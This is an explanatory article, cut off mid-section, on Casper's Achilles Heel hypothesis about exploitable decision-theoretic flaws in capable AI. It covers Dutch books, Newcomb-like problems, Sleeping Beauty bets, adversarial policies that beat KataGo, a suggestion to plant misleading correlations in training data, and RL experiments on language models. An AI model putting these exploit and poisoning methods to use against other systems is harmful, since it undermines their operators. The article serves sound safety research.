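# The Achilles Heel hypothesis: exploitable decision-theoretic weaknesses in capable AI

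## What the Achilles Heel hypothesis claims

According to the Achilles Heel hypothesis, an AI system could outperform every human at reaching its goals and still have a lasting flaw in how it makes decisions. The flaw would do little harm in ordinary use but would cause plain mistakes when someone sets up the right dilemma. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher then at Harvard, proposed the hypothesis and named it after the Greek hero whose only weak spot was the heel by which his mother had held him.

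In *The Achilles Heel Hypothesis*, Casper (2020) argues that a superintelligent system could still make choices that humans can see are bad. This challenges the assumption that humans cannot outsmart a superintelligence because it would recognize any bad choice that they could. Casper suggests looking for dilemmas that would trip up such a system among the paradoxes philosophers have collected, in which a way of reasoning that nearly always works goes badly wrong. A system that picked up the same way of reasoning could also pick up its failures, however good it was at everything else.

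The paper went through nine versions between October 2020 and April 2023. The first, titled *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (the initials stand for artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence), had eight candidate flaws. Casper later added a ninth, based on mathematical logic, though the final version's introduction still has the number eight. The nine are corrigibility (willingness to be switched off or altered); evidential decision theory, or EDT (choosing the act that would be the best news); causal decision theory, or CDT (choosing the act that would cause the best outcome); updateful choice (doing what looks best after an observation, even against the plan one would have committed to before it); the belief that one may be in a simulation; certain assumptions about what one's own existence is evidence for; mishandling of infinite payoffs;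 refusal to assign probabilities in a state of ignorance; and attitudes to proofs about one's own actions that make the agent exploitable through Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

### Expected utility, Dutch books and money pumps

Calling any of these a flaw presupposes a standard of good choice, and the usual one is expected utility. The philosopher Adam Bales illustrates it with a coin. In the example that Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives, a bet on a fair coin pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, so on average it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. The general theory replaces pounds with utilities, which measure how much the agent wants each outcome, and replaces the coin's known odds with the agent's own degrees of belief:

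$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

Here *Cr(s)* is the agent's confidence that the world is in state *s*, and *U(s_a)* is the utility of doing *a* in that state. The agent picks the act with the highest total.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. The agent will pay 59p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 59p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. The bookmaker takes in £1.18 and pays out £1 whatever the weather.

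A money pump makes an agent lose money through a series of trades or games that each look attractive to it. The simplest kind exploits circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds C, it will pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then holds C again but has lost three pence, and it will accept the same trades again.

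The bookmaker in the rain example knows no more about tomorrow's weather than the agent does. Such cases matter for Casper's argument because they show that an exploiter only has to know about the agent's flaw and doesn't have to be smarter than the agent in general.

### The four properties

Casper's central claim is that great skill at reaching goals "does not imply a lack of decision theoretic weaknesses" when an adversary sets up the situation. A weakness must have four properties to count as an Achilles Heel. Each property is easiest to understand through a case that lacks it.

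*Implantability* means that designers could introduce the flaw, either by building it in or through the way the system learns. An exploitable flaw can fail this condition. For example, an agent that considered every positive whole number equally likely would be easy to exploit, because whatever number it saw, it would bet at any odds that a second, hidden number was larger. But standard probability theory has no such distribution (infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero or infinity, never to one), so designers couldn't give it to an agent.

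*Stability* means that the flaw reliably persists over time. A system that wrongly believes a fair coin is biased will make bad bets for a while, but it will correct that belief after a few thousand flips, so its flaw isn't stable.

*Impairment* means that the flaw causes failures in some unusual situations. A system that breaks exact ties alphabetically has a permanent quirk but not an impairment, because the quirk never makes it worse at achieving its goals.

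*Subtlety* means that the flaw does not significantly reduce performance in typical situations. Casper's example of a flaw that isn't subtle is ignoring Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. An agent with this flaw would be vulnerable to simple Dutch books, but it would also handle evidence badly everywhere else, and its designers would notice. Casper rules out badly chosen starting probabilities for the same reason.

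In a summary table, Casper lists instability as a risk for four of the nine candidates, but cautions in a note beneath it that any of the nine could be unstable or spill over into ordinary behaviour.

An Achilles Heel also differs from an ordinary adversarial input, which someone designs to make a machine-learning system fail. For example, tiny alterations to a photograph can lead a classifier to mislabel it. Casper locates that kind of failure in the low-level details of the network, and the Achilles Heel in the decision-making process. Repairing a system's perception and estimates without changing its decision rule would fix the mislabeling, but an agent with circular preferences would still pay pennies to trade in a circle.

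### Possible, likely or lasting

The hypothesis is easily mistaken for a stronger claim. Readers might take it to mean that a highly capable system with such a flaw could exist, that ordinary training will tend to produce these flaws, or that people could keep a flaw in place and rely on it, even in a system able to redesign itself. Any use of the idea for safety would require that people could do this.

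The phrase "does not imply" means only that a highly intelligent system could have these flaws. It leaves open how many such systems have them and whether the flaws last. Casper adds that highly intelligent systems "can stably possess" the flaws, but this claims only that the flaws can last, not that they usually do. The paper's positive results fit this modest reading. They are mostly sufficient conditions, meaning ways of training or teaching a system that would produce a given flaw. Casper also warns against assuming that a particular system has a flaw without testing for it.

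Casper proposes that the hypothesis would be false if developers could rarely or never build a human-level or superhuman system with these failure modes. This test seems weak. The hypothesis claims that such systems are possible, so refuting it requires showing that developers could never build one. Experiments can't show this, because even after a thousand unexploitable systems, the next design could be exploitable. A refutation would need a proof covering every design. People could measure whether such systems are rare, but rarity wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because a flaw that appears in one system in a million is still possible.

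By contrast, little seems to be needed for the hypothesis to be true. If someone adds a rule to a highly capable system that makes it accept one particular bad bet, the hypothesis holds unless high capability somehow forces the system to find and delete that rule. The literal claim is therefore probably correct and not very surprising. The disagreement is over how often such flaws arise without anyone adding them deliberately, and how long they last.

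### The argument that capable systems will avoid exploitation

There is a well-known line of thought on which they should hardly arise at all. Bales reconstructs it from work by Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, and it begins with a theorem. Suppose an agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: it can compare any two options, if only to be indifferent between them.
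- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it ranks A above B above C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

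Such an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, whatever its internal workings. The argument then needs two premises. The first is that any agent violating one of the conditions can be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. The second is that artificial general intelligence won't be vulnerable to such trades, because developers, market selection and AI tools will all have pushed hard towards competence, and giving resources away for nothing is incompetent. It follows that these systems will act as expected-utility maximisers.

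Bales rejects both premises. The one about guaranteed losses breaks down at continuity, for which nobody has produced a money pump. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, or 0.1%, and so on without end. That may be odd, but the agent gets something for its penny, so there is no sure loss. (Elliott Thornley has argued that completeness lacks a money pump as well, at least for AI systems; Bales suspects that it has one.)

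Bales disputes the premise that capable systems will avoid exploitation, starting with the example of company boards. Boards face fierce competition but still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's own ranking is consistent. With three directors, one pair can outvote the third for X over Y, another pair for Y over Z, and another for Z over X. Boards survive this, presumably because hardly anyone exploits it or because voting has advantages that outweigh the weakness. Immunity to exploitation is also less beneficial than it looks. A flaw that no one ever exploits does no harm, and an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose out through fraud, threats or someone else's better information.

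A system that works on making its preferences consistent has less effort left for other things, such as learning finance, and exact expected-utility maximisation over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable. A flawed system can even have a reason to leave the flaw in its successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then a successor with consistent preferences might pay to get A instead of C, which the first system would see as paying for a worse outcome.

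Bales also doubts that the conclusion would be very informative, since one can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility by choosing suitable probabilities and utilities.

The premise that capable systems avoid exploitation matters more to Casper's hypothesis than the conclusion that they maximise expected utility. EDT and CDT both maximise expected utility but differ over which probabilities to use, a dispute Bales sets aside as largely independent. A sound proof that capable systems maximise expected utility would therefore leave some of the nine candidate weaknesses in place. Full immunity to sure losses would weaken the hypothesis more, because several of the candidates work by causing such losses.

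According to Bales, the premise holds only as a tendency. Competitive pressure pushes systems towards unexploitability, especially in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. Systems could therefore still have flaws in rare dilemmas that nobody has yet thought to set up, but they are much less likely to keep a flaw that people know about and regularly exploit.

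### Superhuman Go programs

The best-measured case of a highly skilled AI with an exploitable weakness is in the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it picks moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers trained an opposing program, the adversary, in games against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. They could not see the weights of KataGo's network, but they could run it on any position, and the adversary used it to predict KataGo's replies.

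Their first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. The team then blocked this trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, and trained a new adversary. This one builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but takes none of them, as a sample game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

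This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best humans. At ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs. One of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

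Defences have only partly helped. KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against that defence and two others. One defence used nine alternating rounds of attack and repair, and the other replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer.

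| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defended program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023 network) | "Gift" attack, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023 network) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training (May 2024 network) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, last of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
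| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Defending against any one fixed attack was easy, but new variants still beat the defended programs. Finding a new variant often took a small share of the computing that went into the defended program. The share was under 5% for the attack that won 81% of its games and 26% for the one that won 42%. The defenses did make attacks harder, and the attack with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games once the defended program searched 4,096 positions. Because the transformer was also beaten, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play itself, in which a program trains only against copies of itself.

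KataGo's training site has since released stronger networks, the latest in April 2026, so these win rates describe older versions. The contrast between ordinary and odd play remains. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's leading player, took a two-stone head start against KataGo, lost the first game heavily and won the second (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). A month later the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the top programs even after giving them nine stones, by deliberately playing foolishly (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026).

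The weakness resembles an Achilles Heel. It arose in training, has survived several attempts to remove it, and makes KataGo lose games. It was also so subtle that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited it in the roughly three years since KataGo's release. Nobody planted it, which is some evidence that highly skilled systems can have hidden gaps by default. But the flaw is in how KataGo's network evaluates positions, because it misjudges whether a ring of stones is safe. KataGo's principle of choice, picking the move with the best chance of winning, is a good one for Go and would need no change if that error were corrected.

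KataGo's search assumes the opponent is another KataGo, which this adversary is not. That is the closest thing to a flaw in the reasoning, but more search reduces the losses without eliminating them, and the network misjudges the ring even when it is already on the board and there is no need to predict the opponent's plans.

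## Flaws exposed by predictors, copies and misleading correlations

Three of the nine candidates are rules of choice: EDT, CDT and updateful choice. EDT and CDT recommend the same act in most situations, but different acts in Newcomb-like problems, where an agent's act is evidence about something it doesn't cause, such as a gene the agent was born with, a prediction someone has already made, or the choice of an identical copy.

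EDT picks the act that would be the best news, and CDT the act that would cause the best outcome. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two rules as

$$\text{EDT: } \max_a E(U \mid A=a) \qquad\qquad \text{CDT: } \max_a E(U(a))$$

Here *E(U | A=a)* is the average utility in cases where agents do *a*, and *E(U(a))* is the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to *a* without changing the act's causes.

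Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, has the agent choose as if it were setting the output of a procedure it shares with its copies and predictors. In their usual forms, EDT and CDT have the agent update on what it observes before choosing, but each has an updateless variant, in which the agent sticks to the plan made before the observation.

### Newcomb's problem and what counts as failing

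In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor studies the agent and then sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other is sealed and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the sealed box alone (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, so EDT takes only the sealed box. FDT does too, because the forecast tracks the output of the agent's decision procedure. CDT takes both, because the sealed box is already full or empty and the other box adds $1,000 either way.

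Casper counts this as a failure of CDT, and judges every rule by whether an agent that wants to maximise utility would commit to it in advance. Before the predictor examines it, any such agent would rather be a one-boxer.

Defenders of two-boxing think this test begs the question. Their reply, as *Timeless Decision Theory* presents it, is that the predictor has simply decided to reward irrational people, and a reward doesn't make an irrational act rational. Sjölander complains more generally that decision theorists often say one theory performs better than another without defining performance. Casper does define it, but the definition is very demanding. One of Casper's own examples is a powerful being that destroys any agent using a particular decision rule. Since one can imagine such a being for any rule, every rule fails in some situation.

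Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends two-boxing by asking how the predictor could work. EDT favours one box once accuracy passes 50.05%, and Neal argues that someone could reach this today by using statistical patterns in who takes which box. Neal thinks taking both boxes is plainly right in that case. Near-perfect prediction, however, would require simulating the agent's thoughts, and the agent then couldn't tell whether it was the simulation. If it was, its choice would cause the sealed box to be full or empty. CDT then recommends taking one box, provided the simulated agent cares about what the real one gets.

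For the Achilles Heel hypothesis, whether an adversary can profit matters more than which account of rationality is correct. Newcomb's problem is therefore a poor way to exploit a CDT agent, because the adversary has to put up a million dollars and the agent still gains $1,000.

### The predictor money pump

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer devised a game that takes money from CDT agents. In Stephen Casper's version, a predictor puts a $1 charge in the box it expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other. If *q* is the agent's confidence that the predictor expects it to choose box A, the agent values A at 3 − 4*q* dollars and B at 4*q* − 1. These values always add up to $2, so the agent values at least one box at $1 or more and plays. Against a perfect predictor, it loses $1 every round.

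In Casper's version, the agent agrees to play before it picks a box, so a CDT agent can avoid the loss by declining. When it decides whether to play, it can predict its own later pick like any other fact, and so foresee that the pick will match the forecast and cost it $1. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original prevents this by combining the two choices into one decision. The agent may buy either box for $1, or neither, and the seller has put $3 in each box that she expected it not to buy. A seller who is right 75% of the time makes an average of 25 cents per sale.

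A defender of CDT could reply that such an agent might not be predictable. Whichever box it leans towards, the other one looks better, so its deliberation never settles. Neal makes this point about a similar problem and concludes that the agent in effect chooses at random, so nobody could predict its choice even 80% of the time without simulating its thoughts in detail. If the final choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss, the agent gains an average of $1 a round in Casper's version. It loses money on average only if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time.

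This defence is weaker for software than for people, because anyone with a copy of a program and its random seed can replay the toss. Considering that it might be the simulation doesn't help a CDT agent either, because it would still treat the other instance's pick as fixed and find a box that looks worth at least $1.

### Evidential choice and misleading correlations

EDT has trouble when an act is correlated with an outcome it doesn't affect. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer. Suppose that smoking adds 10 units of utility and cancer subtracts 100, that the lesion always leads to cancer, and that 80% of smokers have the lesion but only 20% of non-smokers do. EDT assigns smoking an expected utility of 10 − 80 = −70 and abstaining −20, so an EDT agent abstains. Abstaining doesn't remove the lesion, so the agent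 loses the 10 units from smoking without lowering its risk of cancer. CDT and FDT agents both smoke.

The tickle defence is an argument that EDT can handle the smoking lesion problem correctly. If the lesion works by producing an urge to smoke, the agent can notice the urge before choosing. Suppose that 80% of people with the urge have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. For someone with the urge, smoking is then worth −70 and abstaining −80, so an EDT agent smokes. Casper notes exceptions for an agent that can't observe its own inclinations and for one that believes it belongs to a group whose members decide in much the same way.

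Another defence is ratification, which allows only choices that the agent would still endorse after learning it had made them. An agent that knew it would abstain would conclude that it probably lacked the lesion, and would then prefer to smoke.

Neither defence works when the correlation is perfect. In XOR blackmail, an honest and all-knowing blackmailer tells the agent that either it will pay $100 or it has a lesion that will harm it later, but not both. Paying would mean the agent has no lesion, so an EDT agent pays. Knowing more about itself does not weaken the correlation.

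The cost of paying is clearer across a population. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 agents have the lesion, and that the blackmailer sends the message whenever it would be true. If all the agents are payers, the 9,900 healthy ones receive it and pay a total of $990,000. If all are refusers, only the 100 with the lesion receive it and nobody pays, but the number who fall ill is still 100.

Casper lists this as a flaw of EDT, but it is equally a flaw of choosing after updating on the message. Before any message arrives, a policy of paying is no evidence about one's genes, so an evidential agent that chose its policy then would refuse to pay.

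An all-knowing blackmailer is hard to find. Casper mentions that an attacker could more practically plant the correlation in the training data. If an EDT system came to believe that agents like it do well when they take some harmful act, it could take the act for that reason alone.

### Choosing after the observation

The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem isolates updateful choice. The rules are the same, except that the agent can see into both boxes. If it sees $1,000,000 in one and $1,000 in the other, both EDT and CDT recommend taking both, because the agent already knows what the boxes contain. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so both kinds of agent get only $1,000. An agent that reliably takes only the large box, even when it can see the money in both, gets $1,000,000.

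Casper also treats counterfactual mugging as a failure of CDT. A predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $1, and on heads it pays $10 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50 per toss. But once the coin has landed tails, an EDT agent also refuses to pay, because paying is no longer evidence of any reward. The case therefore belongs under updateful choice.

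### The insurance problem

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a trap for CDT that needs no predictor. In his version of the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion harms only people who smoke. Over three-quarters of those who smoke carry it, against less than a quarter of those who don't. After choosing whether to smoke, the agent may bet that it either smoked and has the lesion or abstained and lacks it. The agent gains 0.50 if it wins the bet and loses 1.50 otherwise.

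| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke, bet | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Smoke, don't bet | −1 | 1 |
| Abstain, bet | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Abstain, don't bet | 0 | 0 |

EDT abstains and bets. CDT's choices depend on the agent's prior confidence *p* that it has the lesion, and on how it handles a sequence of choices. A CDT agent that makes one decision at a time values smoking at 1 − 2*p*, so it smokes if *p* is below 0.5. After smoking, it is more than 75% confident that it has the lesion, so it takes the bet. It is then certain to lose 0.50, when it could have refused both and lost nothing.

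The loss requires an agent that decides in steps and foresees its own later bet. Such an agent knows it will bet whether or not it smokes, so it compares −0.5 for smoking with 0.5 − 2*p* for abstaining, and smokes if *p* is above 0.5. Casper is mistaken that an agent with *p* above 0.5 suffers the same loss if it treats the problem as a single decision with four options. That agent would never choose a certain −0.5 when it could get 0 by neither smoking nor betting.

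The instability Neal describes protects an agent that takes one decision at a time, because leaning towards smoking is evidence of the lesion. If the correlation is 80%, a firm intention to smoke raises *p* to 0.8, where abstaining looks better, and a firm intention to abstain lowers it to 0.2, where smoking looks better. An agent that foresees its bet is not protected, because the rise in *p* from leaning towards smoking strengthens its case for smoking. It can therefore settle on a certain loss.

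### Which rule does training teach?

Casper also proposes ways that training could produce each rule. Many reinforcement-learning methods, which teach a system through rewards, estimate the value of a situation from the present reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

$$V(s_t)=E[r(s_t)]+\gamma\,E[V(s_{t+1})]$$

A system that finds itself in front of two full boxes learns that taking both is worth more, because the sum used to value each choice leaves out anything earlier. Casper says this pushes the system towards updateful choice.

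Crediting each act with the reward from the whole episode, including what came earlier, is the suggested way to teach updateless choice, but it doesn't work in the transparent-box game. The agent earns nothing before it chooses, so the whole-episode reward is the same as the reward from the choice onwards, which is $1,001,000 for taking both full boxes and $1,000,000 for taking only the large one. Any earlier rewards would only add noise, because the agent would already have them when it acted and they would be the same on average for either act. Training could teach one-boxing by comparing whole policies, because policies that leave the small box behind find the large one full more often.

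Casper also proposes that the feedback a system gets affects which decision theory it learns. A system that learns only from what actually happened should drift towards EDT, because one-boxers get more money. If it also learns what its other options would have yielded, it should drift towards CDT.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows that the EDT half of this depends on what the predictor predicts. The paper studies learners that estimate the value of each act from the rewards they receive, in environments that respond to the learner's policy (its probabilities of taking each act). In its version of Newcomb's problem, the sealed box holds 10 with a probability equal to the learner's chance of one-boxing, and the other box always holds 5. A learner that one-boxes half the time gets 5 on average when it takes one box and 10 when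 it takes both. Two-boxing yields 5 more on average whatever the learner's policy, so the learner shifts towards two-boxing until it does little else. It then gets 5 a round, while a constant one-boxer would get 10.

Their general theorem is that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it takes must be the best available, given how the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A learner that stops exploring could get stuck on one-boxing, and in some other problems certain learners never settle on a policy.

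The result changes if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing 6, and the learner one-boxes, as Casper expects. Bell and colleagues consider prediction of the policy more realistic for AI, because software can make its individual acts look random while its source code reveals the odds. In their everyday example, drivers who know that a type of self-driving car is always careful cut it off more often, so the car's reward depends on its known policy as well as on what it does at a given junction.

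### The Kimi experiment

The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) tests whether this pressure also changes what a language model believes about decision theory. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, on 32 stories about rival fishing boats, market stalls and the like. In each story, Kimi and another instance of itself chose separately whether to cooperate. In the basic version, each got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

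For each story, the experimenters sampled 16 runs, graded each by its average score against the other 15, and reinforced the runs that scored above the group's average. If eight runs cooperate, each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages (7 − 8)/15 ≈ −0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 16/15 ≈ 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, so training strengthens defection and weakens cooperation by equal amounts. Defectors score higher than cooperators in any mixed group, so training keeps favoring defection until nearly every run defects and scores close to 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated.

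The change also appeared outside the stories. In 1,000 samples, the trained Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before training to name CDT as the correct decision theory. The experimenters also tested Kimi on DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes 407 of them as capability questions with objectively correct answers and 130 as questions about attitudes. On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. Kimi still got just under 90% of the capability questions right, against 40% for random guessing, so it still understood the subject after its view changed.

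Defection alone wouldn't show that Kimi had adopted CDT. An EDT agent that knew its exact probability of cooperating would also defect, because its own act would tell it nothing new about its twin. The shift in Kimi's abstract opinions is better evidence. But the experimenters chose a set-up that made the effect easy to find, and they think developers are very unlikely to train on anything this close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. Developers can also remove the pressure to defect by rewarding copies for their joint score, which makes mutual cooperation the best result.

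Other current models tend to favour alternatives to CDT. The experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each which decision theory is correct, and both answered FDT every time. In an informal survey in early 2026, all seven chatbots one-boxed, and the six that answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke. These answers fit FDT, but they also fit EDT with the tickle defence.

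DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing when the survey's million-dollar prize was cut to $1,001. The switch may have been principled, because EDT also two-boxes in this case. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. The survey used only a few prompts, asked for "personal" answers, and ran partly from accounts with saved preferences. It also recorded only what models say about famous puzzles they have read about, so it doesn't show what they do in unfamiliar situations.

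### When agents meet their own copies

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested behaviour more directly by having nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and most of their reasoning was about their own payoff. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT does. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. Each rate is based on only ten samples.

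Kundu and colleagues point out that interacting agents already often run on the same family of models, if not the same system. This weakens the case for calling CDT a subtle flaw. CDT looked harmless when only the predictor in a philosopher's thought experiment could expose it, but two CDT copies will now get nothing in ordinary dealings where they could have had a point each. A company running both copies would see the loss and have good commercial reasons to train the flaw away. If the copies work for different customers, nobody may see both sides' results, and the flaw could last longer. Developers might also teach a model to cooperate with its copies as a special habit without changing how it reasons about predictors, which would leave a flaw much closer to an Achilles Heel.

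Agents that cooperate with similar agents can also be exploited. In the same experiments, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. An opponent that had nothing in common with them could announce a high score, wait for them to cooperate, and defect.

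## Flaws in reasoning about one's existence, infinity, ignorance and proof

An agent that may be one of several copies, or that may have forgotten an earlier awakening, has to judge which instance it is before it can bet sensibly. Casper argues that someone could exploit the assumptions behind this judgment, and finds similar weaknesses in how an agent handles infinite payoffs, complete ignorance and proofs about itself.

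### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the rules, but when she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty was certain to wake at least once and so learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of the awakenings follow heads.

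These answers follow from two assumptions that Casper takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under the self-sampling assumption, Beauty reasons as if her current awakening were picked at random from those that actually happen. The probability of heads stays 1/2, and tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday get 1/4 each. Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if it were picked at random from all the awakenings that could have happened, so each of the three possible awakenings gets 1/3.

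A halfer who uses CDT will accept every bet in this Dutch book, which Casper adapts from one by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −$13 | +$16 |
| Monday bet, on waking | +$11 | −$9 |
| Tuesday bet, on waking | no bet | −$9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average. When Beauty wakes, she treats her choice on any other day as fixed, so she values the waking bet at 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = $1. A halfer who uses EDT refuses the waking bet because she would take accepting it as evidence that she accepts on both days, which makes it worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 18 = −$3.50. A thirder who uses CDT also refuses it because she values it at about −$2.33.

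A thirder who uses EDT refuses this bet too, but she counts the second tails awakening in both her confidence and the stakes, which makes her too willing to bet on tails. The philosopher R. A. Briggs found a Dutch book against her. For example, she would accept a Sunday bet that wins $9 on heads and loses $8 on tails, then a bet at each awakening that loses $11 on heads and wins $3 on tails, for a total loss of $2 however the coin lands.

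Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, found a variant of the problem in which users of EDT accept bets that guarantee a loss, whether they are halfers or thirders. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has no memory of Monday. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, Beauty can take a bet that pays her $22 if Tuesday's room is grey and costs her $20 if it is the opposite colour. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can take another bet that costs her $24 if Tuesday's room is grey and pays her $9 if it is the opposite colour.

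Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three equally likely cases remain, and the second coin landed on opposite in two of them. Under CDT, the waking bet is worth (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −$2, so she refuses it. Under EDT, accepting in the white room is evidence that she also accepts in the black one, so the bet is worth (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = +$4 and she accepts it. With EDT she therefore loses $2 in total, whether the second coin landed on grey (22 − 24) or opposite (−20 + 9 + 9).

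The error comes from a biased selection of cases. Accepting in a black room loses money only when Monday is black and Tuesday grey, and Beauty can rule out that case when she sees white walls. She therefore counts her black-room bets only where they win. She could avoid this by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other, but Conitzer finds this unreasonable if she knows that wall colour has no influence on her decisions. The bookmaker needs no information that she lacks, since he could take the same drug and go through the experiment with her.

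*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a set of losing bets for the remaining combination, in a generalised version of the problem. So each pairing of a belief with a decision rule loses in some version, and philosophers still disagree about what is at fault. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer answer and blames CDT for the loss. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) argues that Beauty shouldn't maximise the expected value of her bets, and finds that thirders who follow a strategy that is optimal in the long run avoid such Dutch books, while halfers who follow it don't.

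A Beauty who chose her whole plan on Sunday would avoid all of these traps, because she would see that the full set of bets guarantees a loss and that refusing them costs nothing. This suggests that the exploitable flaw is updateful choice, and that the sampling assumption only determines which bets exploit it.

Casper proposes teaching a system either assumption. Rewarding correct guesses once per experiment should favour halfer reasoning, while rewarding them at every awakening should favour thirder reasoning. But a system trained on the bets would learn to refuse the waking bet, which loses an average of $3.50 per experiment. Current chatbots may not start out with the halfer assumption, since all seven surveyed in *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* answered one third.

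The setting is also hard to arrange without side effects, because it requires memory loss or copying. Conitzer shows that copying is enough, using an example in which two Beauties wake in separate rooms and share a bank account. Casper warns that running the setting without deception means repeatedly starting and stopping the system, and that a system deceived about this could draw unpredictable conclusions. Memory loss and copying are less of an obstacle for software than for people, since operators can copy a program or restart it without its memories.

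### Infinite payoffs

In the St. Petersburg game, a player starts with $2 and tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. Each heads doubles the winnings, so the player gets 2^*k* dollars if the first tails comes on toss *k*. The expected payout is

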